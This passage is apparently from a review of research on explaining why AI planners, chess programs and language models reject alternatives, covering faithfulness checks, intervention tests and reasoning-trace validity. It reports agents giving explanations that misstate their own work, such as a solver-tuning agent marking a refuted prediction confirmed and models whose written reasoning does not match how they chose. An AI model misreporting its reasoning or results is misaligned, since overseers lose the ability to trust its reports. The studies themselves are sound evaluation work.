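Later studies of chess networks make it less likely that a human idea will match what decides the move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the activations of a network that plays at grandmaster level. One of their tests, like Schut and colleagues' method, looks for a vector with few non-zero entries, but it separates positions with a known concept from positions without it. They detected concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move. The deeper layers may still contain the concepts in a form that such tests miss.

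A network can also contain information about moves it doesn't choose. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that it processes more than one sequence of moves. The activations may therefore contain some information about the foil even when the program runs no search.

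However, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that finding the right idea inside a network doesn't explain its choice. They read off the move that Leela's network would play if its later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 chess puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the full network played something else. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Its internal record of the winning continuation still influenced the probability of the right move, but not enough for the network to play it.

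Stockfish's analysis wouldn't explain why the network rejected one of these sacrifices, because the sacrifice wins. An explanation based on the middle layers might show that the network had found the win, but not why it played something else. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the later layers favour safe play. They tested this by changing the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

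This is stronger evidence for a reason than a vector or feature that only separates two lines, because changing the suspected cause changed the move. It isn't conclusive, since on a general set of 10,000 puzzles the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. Discouraging caution may simply suit puzzles, which often reward a sacrifice. Still, "it favours safe moves" is a general idea that a learner can use, and there is some evidence here that this preference affected the choice.

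## Checking an explanation against the search record

Comparing each claim in an explanation with the search trace tests whether the explanation is faithful. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, treats faithfulness as a separate question from whether a system can produce an explanation and whether the explanation is correct and useful.

A checker needs only the game to test soundness. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents ACT-Eval, which uses a language model to split chess commentary into small factual claims and test each one with chess tools. One comment contained the claims that a queen move to e4 put the queen in the centre, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter along the e-file. The tools confirmed the first claim and contradicted the other two, because a queen on e4 didn't attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocked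 the file. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong when it wrote commentary without tools, and 9.2% wrong when it had them.

A checker of this kind would accept b2 as the refutation of B in the small alpha-beta tree, because b2 does leave the agent with 0. To test faithfulness, the checker has to look up each claim in the search record.

### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

An explanation of a rejection usually implies that the search examined the foil, found something wrong with it and then dropped it. Four checks test this, and each needs a more detailed record than the one before:

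1. Did the search examine the foil at all? A single entry for the foil is enough.
2. Are the quoted values and counts right? The record has to show whether each value is exact or only a bound.
3. Did the search find the refutation that the explanation cites? The record has to include the replies.
4. Did the search find that refutation before it dropped the foil? The record has to show the order of events.

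In this example, the search took the actions in the order C, B, A. The claim "The search rejected B because of b2" passes the first check because the search read b1. The second check does not apply because the claim contains no figures. The claim fails the third check because the search never read b2.

| Claim | Foil examined? | Figures right? | Refutation found? | Found in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
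| "The search rejected B because of b2." | Yes | None quoted | No | Does not arise |
| "The search found that B was worth 1." | Yes | No, the record is "at most 1" | None cited | Does not arise |
| "The search dropped B because b1 held it to at most 1, and C was worth 3." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth check matters when someone adds to the record after the decision. Suppose a user asks about B, and the program searches B again and saves the result in the same file. The file now contains b2 with a value of 0, so the claim about b2 passes the first three checks. Only the order of events shows that the search found b2 too late to affect the decision.

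If the original search had taken the actions in the order B, C, A, the claim about b2 would pass all four checks. But b1 alone would have put B below C, so the search would have rejected B even without b2. To find out whether a reason made a difference, a researcher has to change it and see whether the choice changes.

### A system that answers from a saved tree

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Siqi Lu and colleagues describe an explainer that checks for evidence before it answers. It has five parts:

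1. The planner saves its search tree at each decision. Each node holds a visit count, an estimated value, the available actions and the outcomes that followed from them.
2. A language model, Llama 3.3, reads the user's question and extracts the type of question, the situation, the action and, where there is one, the sequence of actions.
3. A test decides whether the saved tree holds enough evidence for an answer.
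4. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the node the question is about, which is quicker than searching again from the start.
5. The language model writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks.

A foil that the search examined can still fail the evidence test if its branch has very few visits. Lu and colleagues tested a version of the test that consisted of rules with a person in the loop.

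The researchers tested the system on FrozenLake, a standard problem in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. The grid is slippery, so the agent doesn't always move in the direction it chooses. They wrote 21 questions, paired each with a saved tree, and marked the correct reading of each question by hand. They then checked whether the answers mentioned key facts.

| What they checked | Correct | Share |
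|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 | 85.7% |
| Situation | 20 of 21 | 95.2% |
| Action | 15 of 21 | 71.4% |
| Sequence of actions | 19 of 21 | 90.5% |
| Whether the tree held enough evidence | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Answer mentions the agent's action | 16 of 21 | 76.2% |
| Answer mentions risk | 19 of 21 | 90.5% |
| Answer mentions the action the user asked about | 19 of 19 | 100% |
| Answer passes all three of these keyword checks | 15 of 21 | 71.4% |

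For why-not questions, the score for identifying the action is the most important one, because that action is the foil. If the language model picks the wrong action, the system consults the wrong branch and runs any new simulations there too, since it takes their starting point from its reading of the question. The answer could then report the tree correctly but be about an action the user didn't ask about.

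A person took part in the evidence test, so its perfect score is little guide to how an automatic version would perform. The other results are imprecise. For example, the Wilson interval for 15 correct answers out of 21 runs from 50% to 86%. Some counts in the paper also disagree. In the text, the answers mention the agent's action in 15 cases and the user's action in 16 of 18, but in the table these counts are 16 and 19 of 19.

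### What a keyword check misses

Lu and colleagues print one answer in full. The user asked why the agent chose Left. The system answered that Left had the highest average value and that Down and Right carried high risks, then listed the data.

| Action | Average value | Risk in the explanation | Risk in the data list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.733 | No figure | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
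| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Up | Missing | Missing | Missing |

If the 78.4% figure for Down is right, Down is riskier than Left, so risk could be a reason to reject it. If the 34.1% figure is right, Down is the safest of the three actions and the stated reason is wrong. Someone would have to check the saved tree to find out which figure is correct.

The answer also leaves out Up, the fourth action in FrozenLake. Lu and colleagues point this out and add that a reader can't tell whether Up was unavailable, underexplored or ignored. They don't comment on the conflicting risks.

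A keyword check can't catch either fault. It looks for mentions of the agent's action and of risk, and this answer has both. It doesn't compare the stated risk with the search tree, and it doesn't require the answer to cover Up, because the user didn't ask about it.

A better checker would match every number to an action and a statistic, then look it up in the search record. It would also compare the actions in the answer with the list of available actions. A reader can check some of the figures by hand. The answer gives Left a total value of −265.91 over 363 visits, and dividing the total by the visits does give −0.733. But it gives no visit counts for Down or Right, so a reader can't judge whether Left's lead of 0.028 over Right is reliable.

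An explanation is easier to check if each claim cites its place in the search record. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which a language model looked for faults in the recorded work of teams of AI agents. When the model had to follow a fixed audit procedure and report format, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that a reader could find in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when it wrote free text. A cited step may exist but not support the finding, so someone still has to read it.

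### Searching the foil again after the decision

Lu and colleagues' fourth step, running more simulations when the search tree is too sparse, is a form of re-search. The agent has already made its decision by then, so the new results about the foil can't have been a reason for it.

In the earlier Monte Carlo example, the program ran 400 simulations. A won 223 of its 359, and B won one of its five. Suppose a user asks why the program didn't choose B, and the explainer runs another 395 simulations of B to bring its total to 400. There are two main possibilities:

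| | B's wins in the original search | B's wins in the new simulations | B's overall average | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is worse than A | 1 of 5 | 119 of 395 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| B is better than A | 1 of 5 | 291 of 395 | 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.77 |

A's interval is 0.57 to 0.67, so in both cases the new simulations separate the two actions, which the original search couldn't do. If B turns out worse, it would be unfaithful to say that the program rejected B because B won only 30% of 400 simulations, since the program had only five simulations of B when it decided. If B turns out better, an explanation based on the combined figures would make the choice of A look irrational, although A was clearly ahead in the original search.

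An honest answer to the second case keeps the two findings apart:

> The program chose A because A had the most visits and the highest average, with 223 wins in 359 simulations. It had tried B only five times, with one win, and explored it little further. After the decision, we ran another 395 simulations of B, and B won 291 of them. B now looks better than A, but the program did not have these results when it chose.

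The explainer can write this only if it still has the original counts. If the program adds new simulations to the same tree, B's node will show 400 visits, with no sign that 395 of them were added later. The simplest precaution is to save a copy of the tree before extending it. Lu and colleagues describe how their system extends the tree but not how it would label the additions.

Baier and Kaisers do separate them. Their program has a "think about" command, which makes it spend more time on an action the user names. The program then shows the most likely continuation from the original search and from the extended one, and reports whether its choice of action has changed. They included the command for actions whose first few simulations may have gone badly by chance.

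A second command, "expect response", repeats the search assuming that the opponent will always answer a particular move with a particular reply. The user might know, for example, that a capture invites an immediate recapture. Any change in the recommendation then depends on the user's assumption as well as the extra search.

Chess programs allow something similar. Most communicate with other software through a standard set of commands, which *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) lists. One of them, "searchmoves", restricts a search to the moves the user chooses. In the small tree, restricting the search to B would replace the bound of "at most 1" with the exact value of 0. Unless the user clears the program's memory, results from earlier searches can affect the new one, so the answer to one question may depend on which questions came before it.

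For some planners, a certificate of optimality can make it unnecessary to repeat the search. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) shows how a planner can write a certificate that lets an independent party verify that no plan has a lower cost. If the planner's choice has such a certificate, no plan containing B can have a lower cost, so rejecting B was sound. However, the certificate need not show when the planner dropped B or what it compared B with.

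### An audit of a solver-tuning agent

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had experts check an agent's explanations against logs. The agent, APEC, tunes a solver for mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best solution when some quantities, such as the number of lorries to send, must be whole numbers. The solver searches a tree of partial solutions and logs its progress. APEC can change 42 of the solver's many settings, and a poor choice can make the solver take many times longer.

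APEC uses a language model to decide what to try. Before each run, it states why a change should help and predicts how particular log entries will change. It then reads the new log and records the prediction as confirmed, refuted or unexplained. These verdicts often include reasons for rejecting a setting. On one problem, APEC tried increasing the solver's use of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions. The time per node rose to 12.0 milliseconds, and APEC attributed this to the heuristics. That was an inference, because the log showed the time per node but not how much of it the heuristics took. APEC then tested lighter heuristics, and the time per node fell to 0.35 milliseconds.

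The experts reviewed 60 verdicts, ten from each of six sets of problems. To avoid picking favourable cases, the researchers selected them with a fixed scrambling of their identification codes, without regard to how well the agent had done. For each verdict, the experts compared the explanation with the original prediction, the settings that actually changed, the runs that the agent cited for comparison, and the logs. They chose among three judgements:

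| Judgement | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The verdict follows from what the agent predicted and what the log shows | 45 |
| Contradicted | An important claim conflicts with the evidence | 9 |
| Insufficient | The explanation credits a cause that the comparison can't isolate | 6 |

In one contradicted case, APEC predicted that a change would reduce the time needed to process each node, and recorded the prediction as confirmed when the solver ran faster. But the time per node had risen from 0.338 to 0.784 milliseconds, and the run was faster because the solver processed fewer nodes. Checking only whether the solver ran faster would not have revealed the mistake.

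In some of the insufficient cases, the agent changed several settings at once and credited one of them with the result. In others, it explained a small difference in running time between two runs whose logs showed identical searches. Such differences can be noise, since ten runs on one problem with the same settings took between 61.7 and 67.5 seconds.

Luo and colleagues warn that 45 out of 60 describes only this sample and isn't an estimate of how often APEC is right in general. Each set of problems contributed the same number of verdicts regardless of its size, and some problems appeared more than once. The audit also left out 175 of the 533 tuning sessions because the agent wasn't told to record verdicts in those sessions. Even a supported explanation is only consistent with the log, which isn't proof of what happened inside the solver.

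The option of recording "unexplained" seems useful for search explanations too. APEC used it for 173 of the 2,505 verdicts that the researchers could classify. It recommended something other than the default settings in 274 cases, and 56 of those recommendations depended at some point on an improvement it had labelled unexplained. An explainer required to always give a reason would have had to invent one in those cases.

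An earlier experiment shows why the quality of the record matters. Luo and colleagues studied 699 tuning sessions in which an agent was given only the raw logs. In one, the agent concluded that the solver had found its first workable solution after 166 seconds, when the log showed one after 5.67 seconds. In another, it reported that heuristics had taken 16.86 seconds, a quantity that does not appear in the log. In response, the researchers had ordinary code calculate the important figures and label each one with how far the agent could trust it and when the agent could compare it with other runs. These labels serve the same purpose as the flag that marks a score as a bound.

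### When the record is incomplete or misleading

The checks assume that the record is complete, but few records are. A Monte Carlo program usually doesn't record the moves it plays at random. If an explanation cites one of these moves, the third check will fail even though the move occurred and lowered B's average.

People also shorten records to make them readable. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system that uses Monte Carlo tree search to develop research ideas. The published tree shows a failed branch but omits many other nodes for clarity. A checker that has only a shortened tree might wrongly conclude that the search never examined the foil.

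Chess programs may not send the information needed to check an explanation. Under the rules in *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)*, a program reports its best line of play and marks any score that is only a bound. It can also report a refutation for each move it rejects, but this option is off by default. The same message can instead contain the best answer to a move that the program hasn't refuted, so a checker can't rely on the "refutation" label to show that a move was refuted.

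Users can ask a chess program for its several best lines instead of one, but the fuller record would then come from a different search than the one that would have chosen the move. Stockfish's documentation advises against requesting several lines for anyone who wants the strongest move, because the program has to use computation on the other lines.

Pruning leaves gaps that are harder to interpret. According to the documentation, Stockfish 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per position when it searches 50 levels deep, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. It may return to a discarded branch in a later, deeper pass. If the record has no entry for a reply, the program may have pruned it, overwritten the result or never reached the position. Each case would need a different answer to "why not?".

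When different sequences of moves reach the same position, a program may reuse its earlier results, which complicates both visit counts and timing. In *Katago's Inefficient Reversion*, a forum discussion about the Go program KataGo, one contributor explains that a single visit to a shared position can count as many visits at the top of the tree. A visit count may therefore match the record but overstate how much work the program did. In an alpha-beta search, the program may have found the refutation of B while examining A, before it looked at B. The refutation then passes the timing check, but an account of how the search found it would have to mention A.

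When several processors search at once, it is harder to tell which event came before another. One processor may find b2 just after another has dropped B, and a log without precise times won't show the order. Repeating the search may not help. A contributor to *Stockfish randomicity* (2023), a discussion on a chess programming forum, writes that a parallel search can't be both efficient and repeatable, and that even a search on one processor can choose different moves if the user changes the size of the memory table. An explainer that needs the original trace should therefore save it during the search.

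Some programs have no search tree to save. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, trained a model called QUEEN on explanations of why one move is best and why the alternatives are worse. QUEEN built these explanations by analysing the positions after its leading candidate moves. It learned to write such explanations directly, so when it explains a rejected move during a game, any search behind that explanation may have taken place in training, on other positions.

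Other language models write out their reasoning before they move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to convert such text into search trees, with instructions to include only moves explicitly named in the text. A checker could apply all four checks to such a tree, but it would be comparing the explanation with what the model wrote, which may not include everything that affected the move.

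For programs that do search, a small addition to the log would solve many of these problems. Each time the program drops an action available in the current position, it could record the pass, the reply or pruning rule that ruled the action out, the value or bound, and the action it was compared with. The entry for B would be "dropped after b1, at most 1, compared with C at 3". In a chess position with 35 legal moves, a search with 20 passes would need at most about 700 entries.

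## Whether a reason the agent states affects its choice

An intervention test checks whether a stated reason affected the choice. A researcher removes the defect the agent cites, runs the decision again and sees whether the foil does better. If a delivery planner gives a closed bridge as its reason for rejecting a route, the researcher marks the bridge as open, changes nothing else and runs the planner again.

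The test also works in the other direction. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes adding one factor to the input, then checking whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out a factor that changed the decision or cites one that didn't.

### Repairing B in the small tree

In the alpha-beta example, when the search takes the actions in the order C, B, A, it drops B because b1 limits B to at most 1 and C is already worth 3. We can test that reason by raising b1 from 1 to 7 and searching again. The new b1 no longer rules B out, so the search goes on to b2, which is worth 0, and rejects B anyway.

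The choice stays the same after we repair b1, even though b1 made the original search reject B. B already had a second defect, b2, but the search could reject B without finding it until we repaired b1. An unchanged choice therefore doesn't prove that the stated reason had no effect.

| Edit | What the search records for B | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 1, after b1 | A |
| b1 raised to 7 | 0, after b1 and b2 | A |
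| b2 raised to 7 | At most 1, after b1 | A |
| Both raised to 7 | 7 | B |

Raising b1 changes the search trace, but raising b2 doesn't, because the original search never reads b2. The action taken is the same in both cases, so checking only the action can't distinguish the true claim ("because of b1") from the false one ("because of b2").

A repair can also raise the foil's value without making the agent choose it. If b2 were 9, raising b1 to 3.5 would make B worth 3.5. B would then beat C, which was the reason for dropping B, but A would still be better at 4. If the agent provides a value for the foil, it is therefore worth measuring that value as well as the choice.

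The chess position from the first section has a similar problem. Moving White's h-pawn to h3 gives the king an escape square, so taking the pawn on d5 no longer allows checkmate. But the program that looks at Black's replies still takes the knight, as does the crude one that only counts captured material. To tell the two programs apart, we also have to remove the knight from the board. Then the program that looks at replies captures the d5 pawn only when the h-pawn is on h3, while the crude program captures it whether the h-pawn is on h2 or h3.

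### Supplying a fact that a language model calls missing

A researcher can edit the text a language model reads, even when the model answers directly and has no search tree to edit. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave models questions with four or six candidate answers, each with a short profile. The model chose a candidate, then named one it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked.

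In one of the questions, Rastogi asked Llama 3.1 which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi asked the question again in five versions, each in a new conversation so that the model had no access to its earlier answer.

| Version | Change to the profiles | Model's choice |
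|---|---|---|
| Unedited check | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Fact at the named rival | *The Hole in the Wall* gains a sentence saying that the director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Irrelevant sentence at the named rival | *The Hole in the Wall* gains a sentence about a season of Chilean football | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Fact at an unmentioned candidate | Another film gains the sentence about the director's death | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
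| Irrelevant sentence at an unmentioned candidate | That other film gains the sentence about football | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The added fact isn't true of *The Hole in the Wall*, but it doesn't need to be, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile lacked the information. The irrelevant sentences show how much the choice changes just because a profile was edited, and editing the unmentioned candidate's profile shows whether it matters which profile is edited. In the unedited check, the model gave the same answer to the same text in all 1,264 cases.

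In this example, only the missing fact at the named rival changed the choice. The full results are less clear. Rastogi tested three models with four candidates, three other models with four, and the first three again with six. The table counts the questions on which the model chose the edited candidate in only one of two versions. The p-values are corrected for twelve comparisons, and the usual significance threshold is 0.05.

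| Comparison | First models, four candidates | Other models, four candidates | First models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact against irrelevant sentence, named rival | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1.0) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.15) |
| Fact against irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.24) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.25) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Named rival against unmentioned candidate, fact | 34 to 18 (p = 0.24) | 15 to 18 (p = 1.0) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
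| Named rival against unmentioned candidate, irrelevant sentence | 19 to 9 (p = 0.35) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.0) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The first entry is the best evidence that stated reasons matter. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 8.26, and the result holds when any one of the three models is left out. But the difference is only 18 questions out of about 380, or roughly 5%. The reason may still have mattered on some of the other questions, since a rival can have a second fault that keeps it from being chosen, as B does in the small tree.

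Rastogi designed the experiment to detect an effect at the unmentioned candidate, with the first models and four candidates. If a model really favours candidates whose profiles give a date of death, adding one should help any candidate that lacks it. The result was in that direction, at 17 to 6, but was not significant after correction. With six candidates it was significant after correction, but only because of one model, Mistral, without which the p-value rises to 0.30 even before correction.

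The attempt to repeat the findings on three other models also failed. Too few choices changed for Rastogi to tell whether those models behave differently or the sample was too small. All three models come from the Qwen family or build on it, so even a successful repeat would have been a narrow test of whether the findings generalize.

The strongest result came from sentences irrelevant to the stated reason. With six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence drew the model to the named rival alone on 36 questions and to the unmentioned candidate alone on nine, an odds ratio of 4.00. This may be because the named rival is usually the model's second choice. Before any edit, the models gave it about twice the probability of the unmentioned candidate, so a small disturbance might change the decision. A check on candidates with similar starting probabilities had too few cases to settle this. Whatever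 the cause, a study without the irrelevant sentences would have attributed some of the effect of editing the rival's profile to the missing fact.

The fact has more effect than the irrelevant sentence on both the choices and the probabilities. But with six candidates, the irrelevant sentence raised the unmentioned candidate's probability more than the named rival's, which is the opposite of the pattern in the choices. Rastogi tested three explanations for this disagreement and found support for none of them.

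The fact had a larger effect than the irrelevant sentence in all six comparisons, which suggests a small real effect. However, the two kinds of sentence also differ in how natural they are for the model. On the third of questions where they were most alike in naturalness, the odds ratio at the named rival fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A new date could also change which answer is right, although with the first models and four candidates the effect was larger on the questions where this couldn't happen.

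In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, an early version of the program that extracted each model's choice recorded the candidate the model had just rejected. With that error, six of the twelve comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four.

About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model called missing. Such a reason is unsound but could still be faithful if the model overlooked the fact when it chose. This experiment can't test that, because there is no missing fact to supply. In a pilot, models gave a reason of this kind in 20.8% of cases without being asked and in 72.5% when asked, while their accuracy stayed at about 68%. Models therefore gave many of the reasons only because they were asked. Rastogi concludes that whether the stated reason caused the original decision is "still unknown".

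### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A researcher can also ask the model, "What would have had to be different for you to choose B?" The answer is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, and the researcher can test it by making the change it describes.

In the small tree, the best answer is that b1 and b2 would both have to be above 4, the value of A. "b1 would have to be 7" is wrong, because the agent would still reject B after that change alone. "Both would have to be 1,000" is right but gives little idea of the values at which the choice changes. A good answer is therefore both valid, meaning that the change produces the other choice, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would.

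In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models could usually manage one but not both. In one task, seven models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to revise each case so that its answer would be the opposite.

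When the researchers didn't ask for a small change, 97.1% of the revisions on the income task were valid, averaged over the models, but most changed far more than necessary. On a similar task about house prices, when OpenAI's o3 had to push its prediction above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house available in 46% of cases, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, validity on the income task fell to 36.3%. No model found the smallest working change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

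Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the failures. Unstable predictions weren't the main problem, since 91.4% of one model's failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, at least for o3, which always identified the closest of four cases in a separate test. In the 30 samples of reasoning they read from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model compared possible changes correctly but never tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as though another system were making the prediction. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

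A newer study is more favourable to large models. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models judge film reviews and decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models then tried to reverse their own answers by making small edits to the text. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the largest models averaged 87% to 94%.

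That doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because the researchers measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review is also easier than finding the exact age at which a prediction changes. When the models first had to list the words behind their answer, their edits matched human judgements of the important words more closely but did not reverse the answer more reliably.

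### Text that looks like a search

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, comparing options, following one for a few steps and going back when it fails. The text reads like a search trace, but a search program logs the operations that determine its choice, whereas a language model learns to produce the text as part of its output. Training often rewards only the final answer, so the text need not describe how the model reached it.

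Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied this in a setting where they could check every step. They trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a correct path and the trace of an A* search. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and gives each a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the number of rows plus columns between the cell and the goal. A cell five steps from the start, with four columns and three rows to go, scores 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. The search repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score and adds its neighbours to the list. The trace records g and h for every cell the search adds or takes, so it also shows when the search did not take a cell because others had lower scores.

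After training, the models wrote a trace and then a path for each new maze. A checking program replayed the trace and rejected it if, for example, it entered a wall, took a cell that wasn't on the list or led to a different path from the one the model gave.

One model found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, and 97.7% of those paths came with valid traces. For a model trained on more open mazes, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. Another test used mazes that needed longer searches than any in the model's training. The model solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and only 51.8% of those correct paths had valid traces. A correct path therefore doesn't guarantee a valid trace, though a trace with a single faulty step counts as invalid and may be mostly correct.

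The researchers then trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the trace of a search through a different maze. The paths in the training data were still correct.

| Trace paired with each maze in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | No traces |
| Its own | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's | 83.3% | 0% |

The gap was larger on an unfamiliar type of maze. A model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4% of these mazes, compared with 62.1% for one trained on correct traces. Further training that rewarded correct paths didn't reliably make the traces more valid. In the model trained on open mazes, it raised correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the other model, valid traces stayed at about 97% to 98%.

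Suppose a model trained on swapped traces finds a correct path through a maze, and someone looks in its trace for the reason it didn't turn left at a junction. The trace would describe a search that doesn't fit the maze. Writing a trace still helps the model, since models that wrote traces did far better than the one that didn't. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore show that a trace can help without being a true record of a search, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores the content of its traces.

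Testing whether a stated reason affects the agent's choice requires changing the text of the reason and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. *RFEval* (2026) does this for large reasoning models by inserting altered reasoning. It distinguishes this question from whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

An agent may not even choose the action its stated reasons favor. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to estimate the chance of winning after each of several chess moves and then pick one. Rewarding one model only for good moves raised its rate of finding the best move from 21.5% to 54.1%, but the share of positions in which it picked the move it had rated highest fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. When a model rates the foil above the move it picks, the stated comparison can't explain the choice.

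Training that also checked the model's written claims restored the agreement to 98.5%, with no loss of accuracy. This makes the text more useful, but a model could score just as well by choosing a move first and then writing percentages to fit it.

Written reasoning may also cover less of the decision than it used to, since recent models can solve harder problems without it (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

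### A chess model trained on merged analyses

QUEEN, the chess model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained to explain its choices and rejections, combines the network from Leela Chess Zero, which reads the board, with a small language model, which writes the explanation and names the move. After an initial round of training on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers repeated the following loop seven times:

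1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model separately analyses the position after each of the three moves.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position, for up to five attempts.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8, merges the three analyses into one explanation of why the best move is best and what is wrong with the others. Its instructions forbid it to add chess ideas of its own.
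5. Stockfish compares the new explanation's main line of play with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. The researchers discard the explanation if its move is worse, and train the next version of the model on the rest.

Each round usually produced about 250,000 explanations. The loop resembles a search that looks at three moves and carries back the results, but it returns text as well as numbers. The model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201.

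In the merging step, the best move is chosen before Qwen3.8 writes the explanation. Each of the three analyses ends with a numerical evaluation from the opponent's point of view, and the move with the lowest number becomes the best move. If the numbers are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68, the first move is chosen. The instructions include the line "Do not override this arithmetic rule using the prose". QUEEN therefore learned from explanations written to justify a choice that had already been made, though the reasons may still be good, since they come from the same analyses as the numbers.

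Bhaskar and colleagues evaluate the finished model on three qualities.

| Quality | Test | QUEEN's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32 games against eight chess programs | Rating of 2697 |
| Substantiation | Stockfish checks the predicted line of play for mistakes | No mistakes in 68.8% of puzzles and 66.6% of ordinary positions |
| Coherence | GPT-5.6 Sol gives scores from 1 to 5 | 3.51 for the moves discussed, 2.76 for chess concepts, 4.45 for fluency |

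None of these measures tests whether the reason stated for rejecting a move affected the choice. Accuracy depends only on the moves QUEEN plays, so replacing every explanation with nonsense would not change it. Substantiation covers the line that follows the recommended move, not the lines given against the alternatives. Coherence covers the rejected moves, but the judge compares the text with the position and Stockfish's analysis, so it measures whether the explanation is sound, as does the score for chess motifs.

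The researchers tested whether QUEEN simply copies the move that Leela's network prefers and then attaches a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is fair evidence against simple copying, but the test doesn't address whether QUEEN could reach its own decision first and attach a reason afterwards.

A sample explanation shows how this could happen. QUEEN names a queen move to c2 as best and follows it for several moves before discussing a pawn push to e4. It rejects the pawn move because Black can exchange pawns and bring a knight to g4, where it attacks a bishop. A language model writes from left to right, so the passage about the knight can't have influenced the earlier choice of the queen move. The network may have taken the knight into account before it wrote anything, but the text alone can't show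 whether it did.

An intervention could test whether the stated reason affects QUEEN's choice. A researcher could put White's h-pawn on h3, where it could capture a knight on g4, and see whether QUEEN then chooses the pawn push. As in Rastogi's experiment, the test would need a control, such as moving a pawn that does not affect g4. If QUEEN still chose the queen move, the researcher would have to check whether Black had another good reply to the pawn push, just as b2 keeps B from being chosen after b1 is repaired.

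## Whether explanations of rejected actions help people

An explanation can report an agent's reasons correctly and still be of no use to the person who asked. Researchers who study whether explanations help people measure four different outcomes:

- Preference: which explanation people like better, or how highly they rate it
- Trust: how willing people are to rely on the agent, or how sure they are that it acted correctly
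- Understanding: how well people can describe or predict what the agent does
- Task success: how well people do something with the explanation's help, such as finding a fault in the agent or choosing a good move

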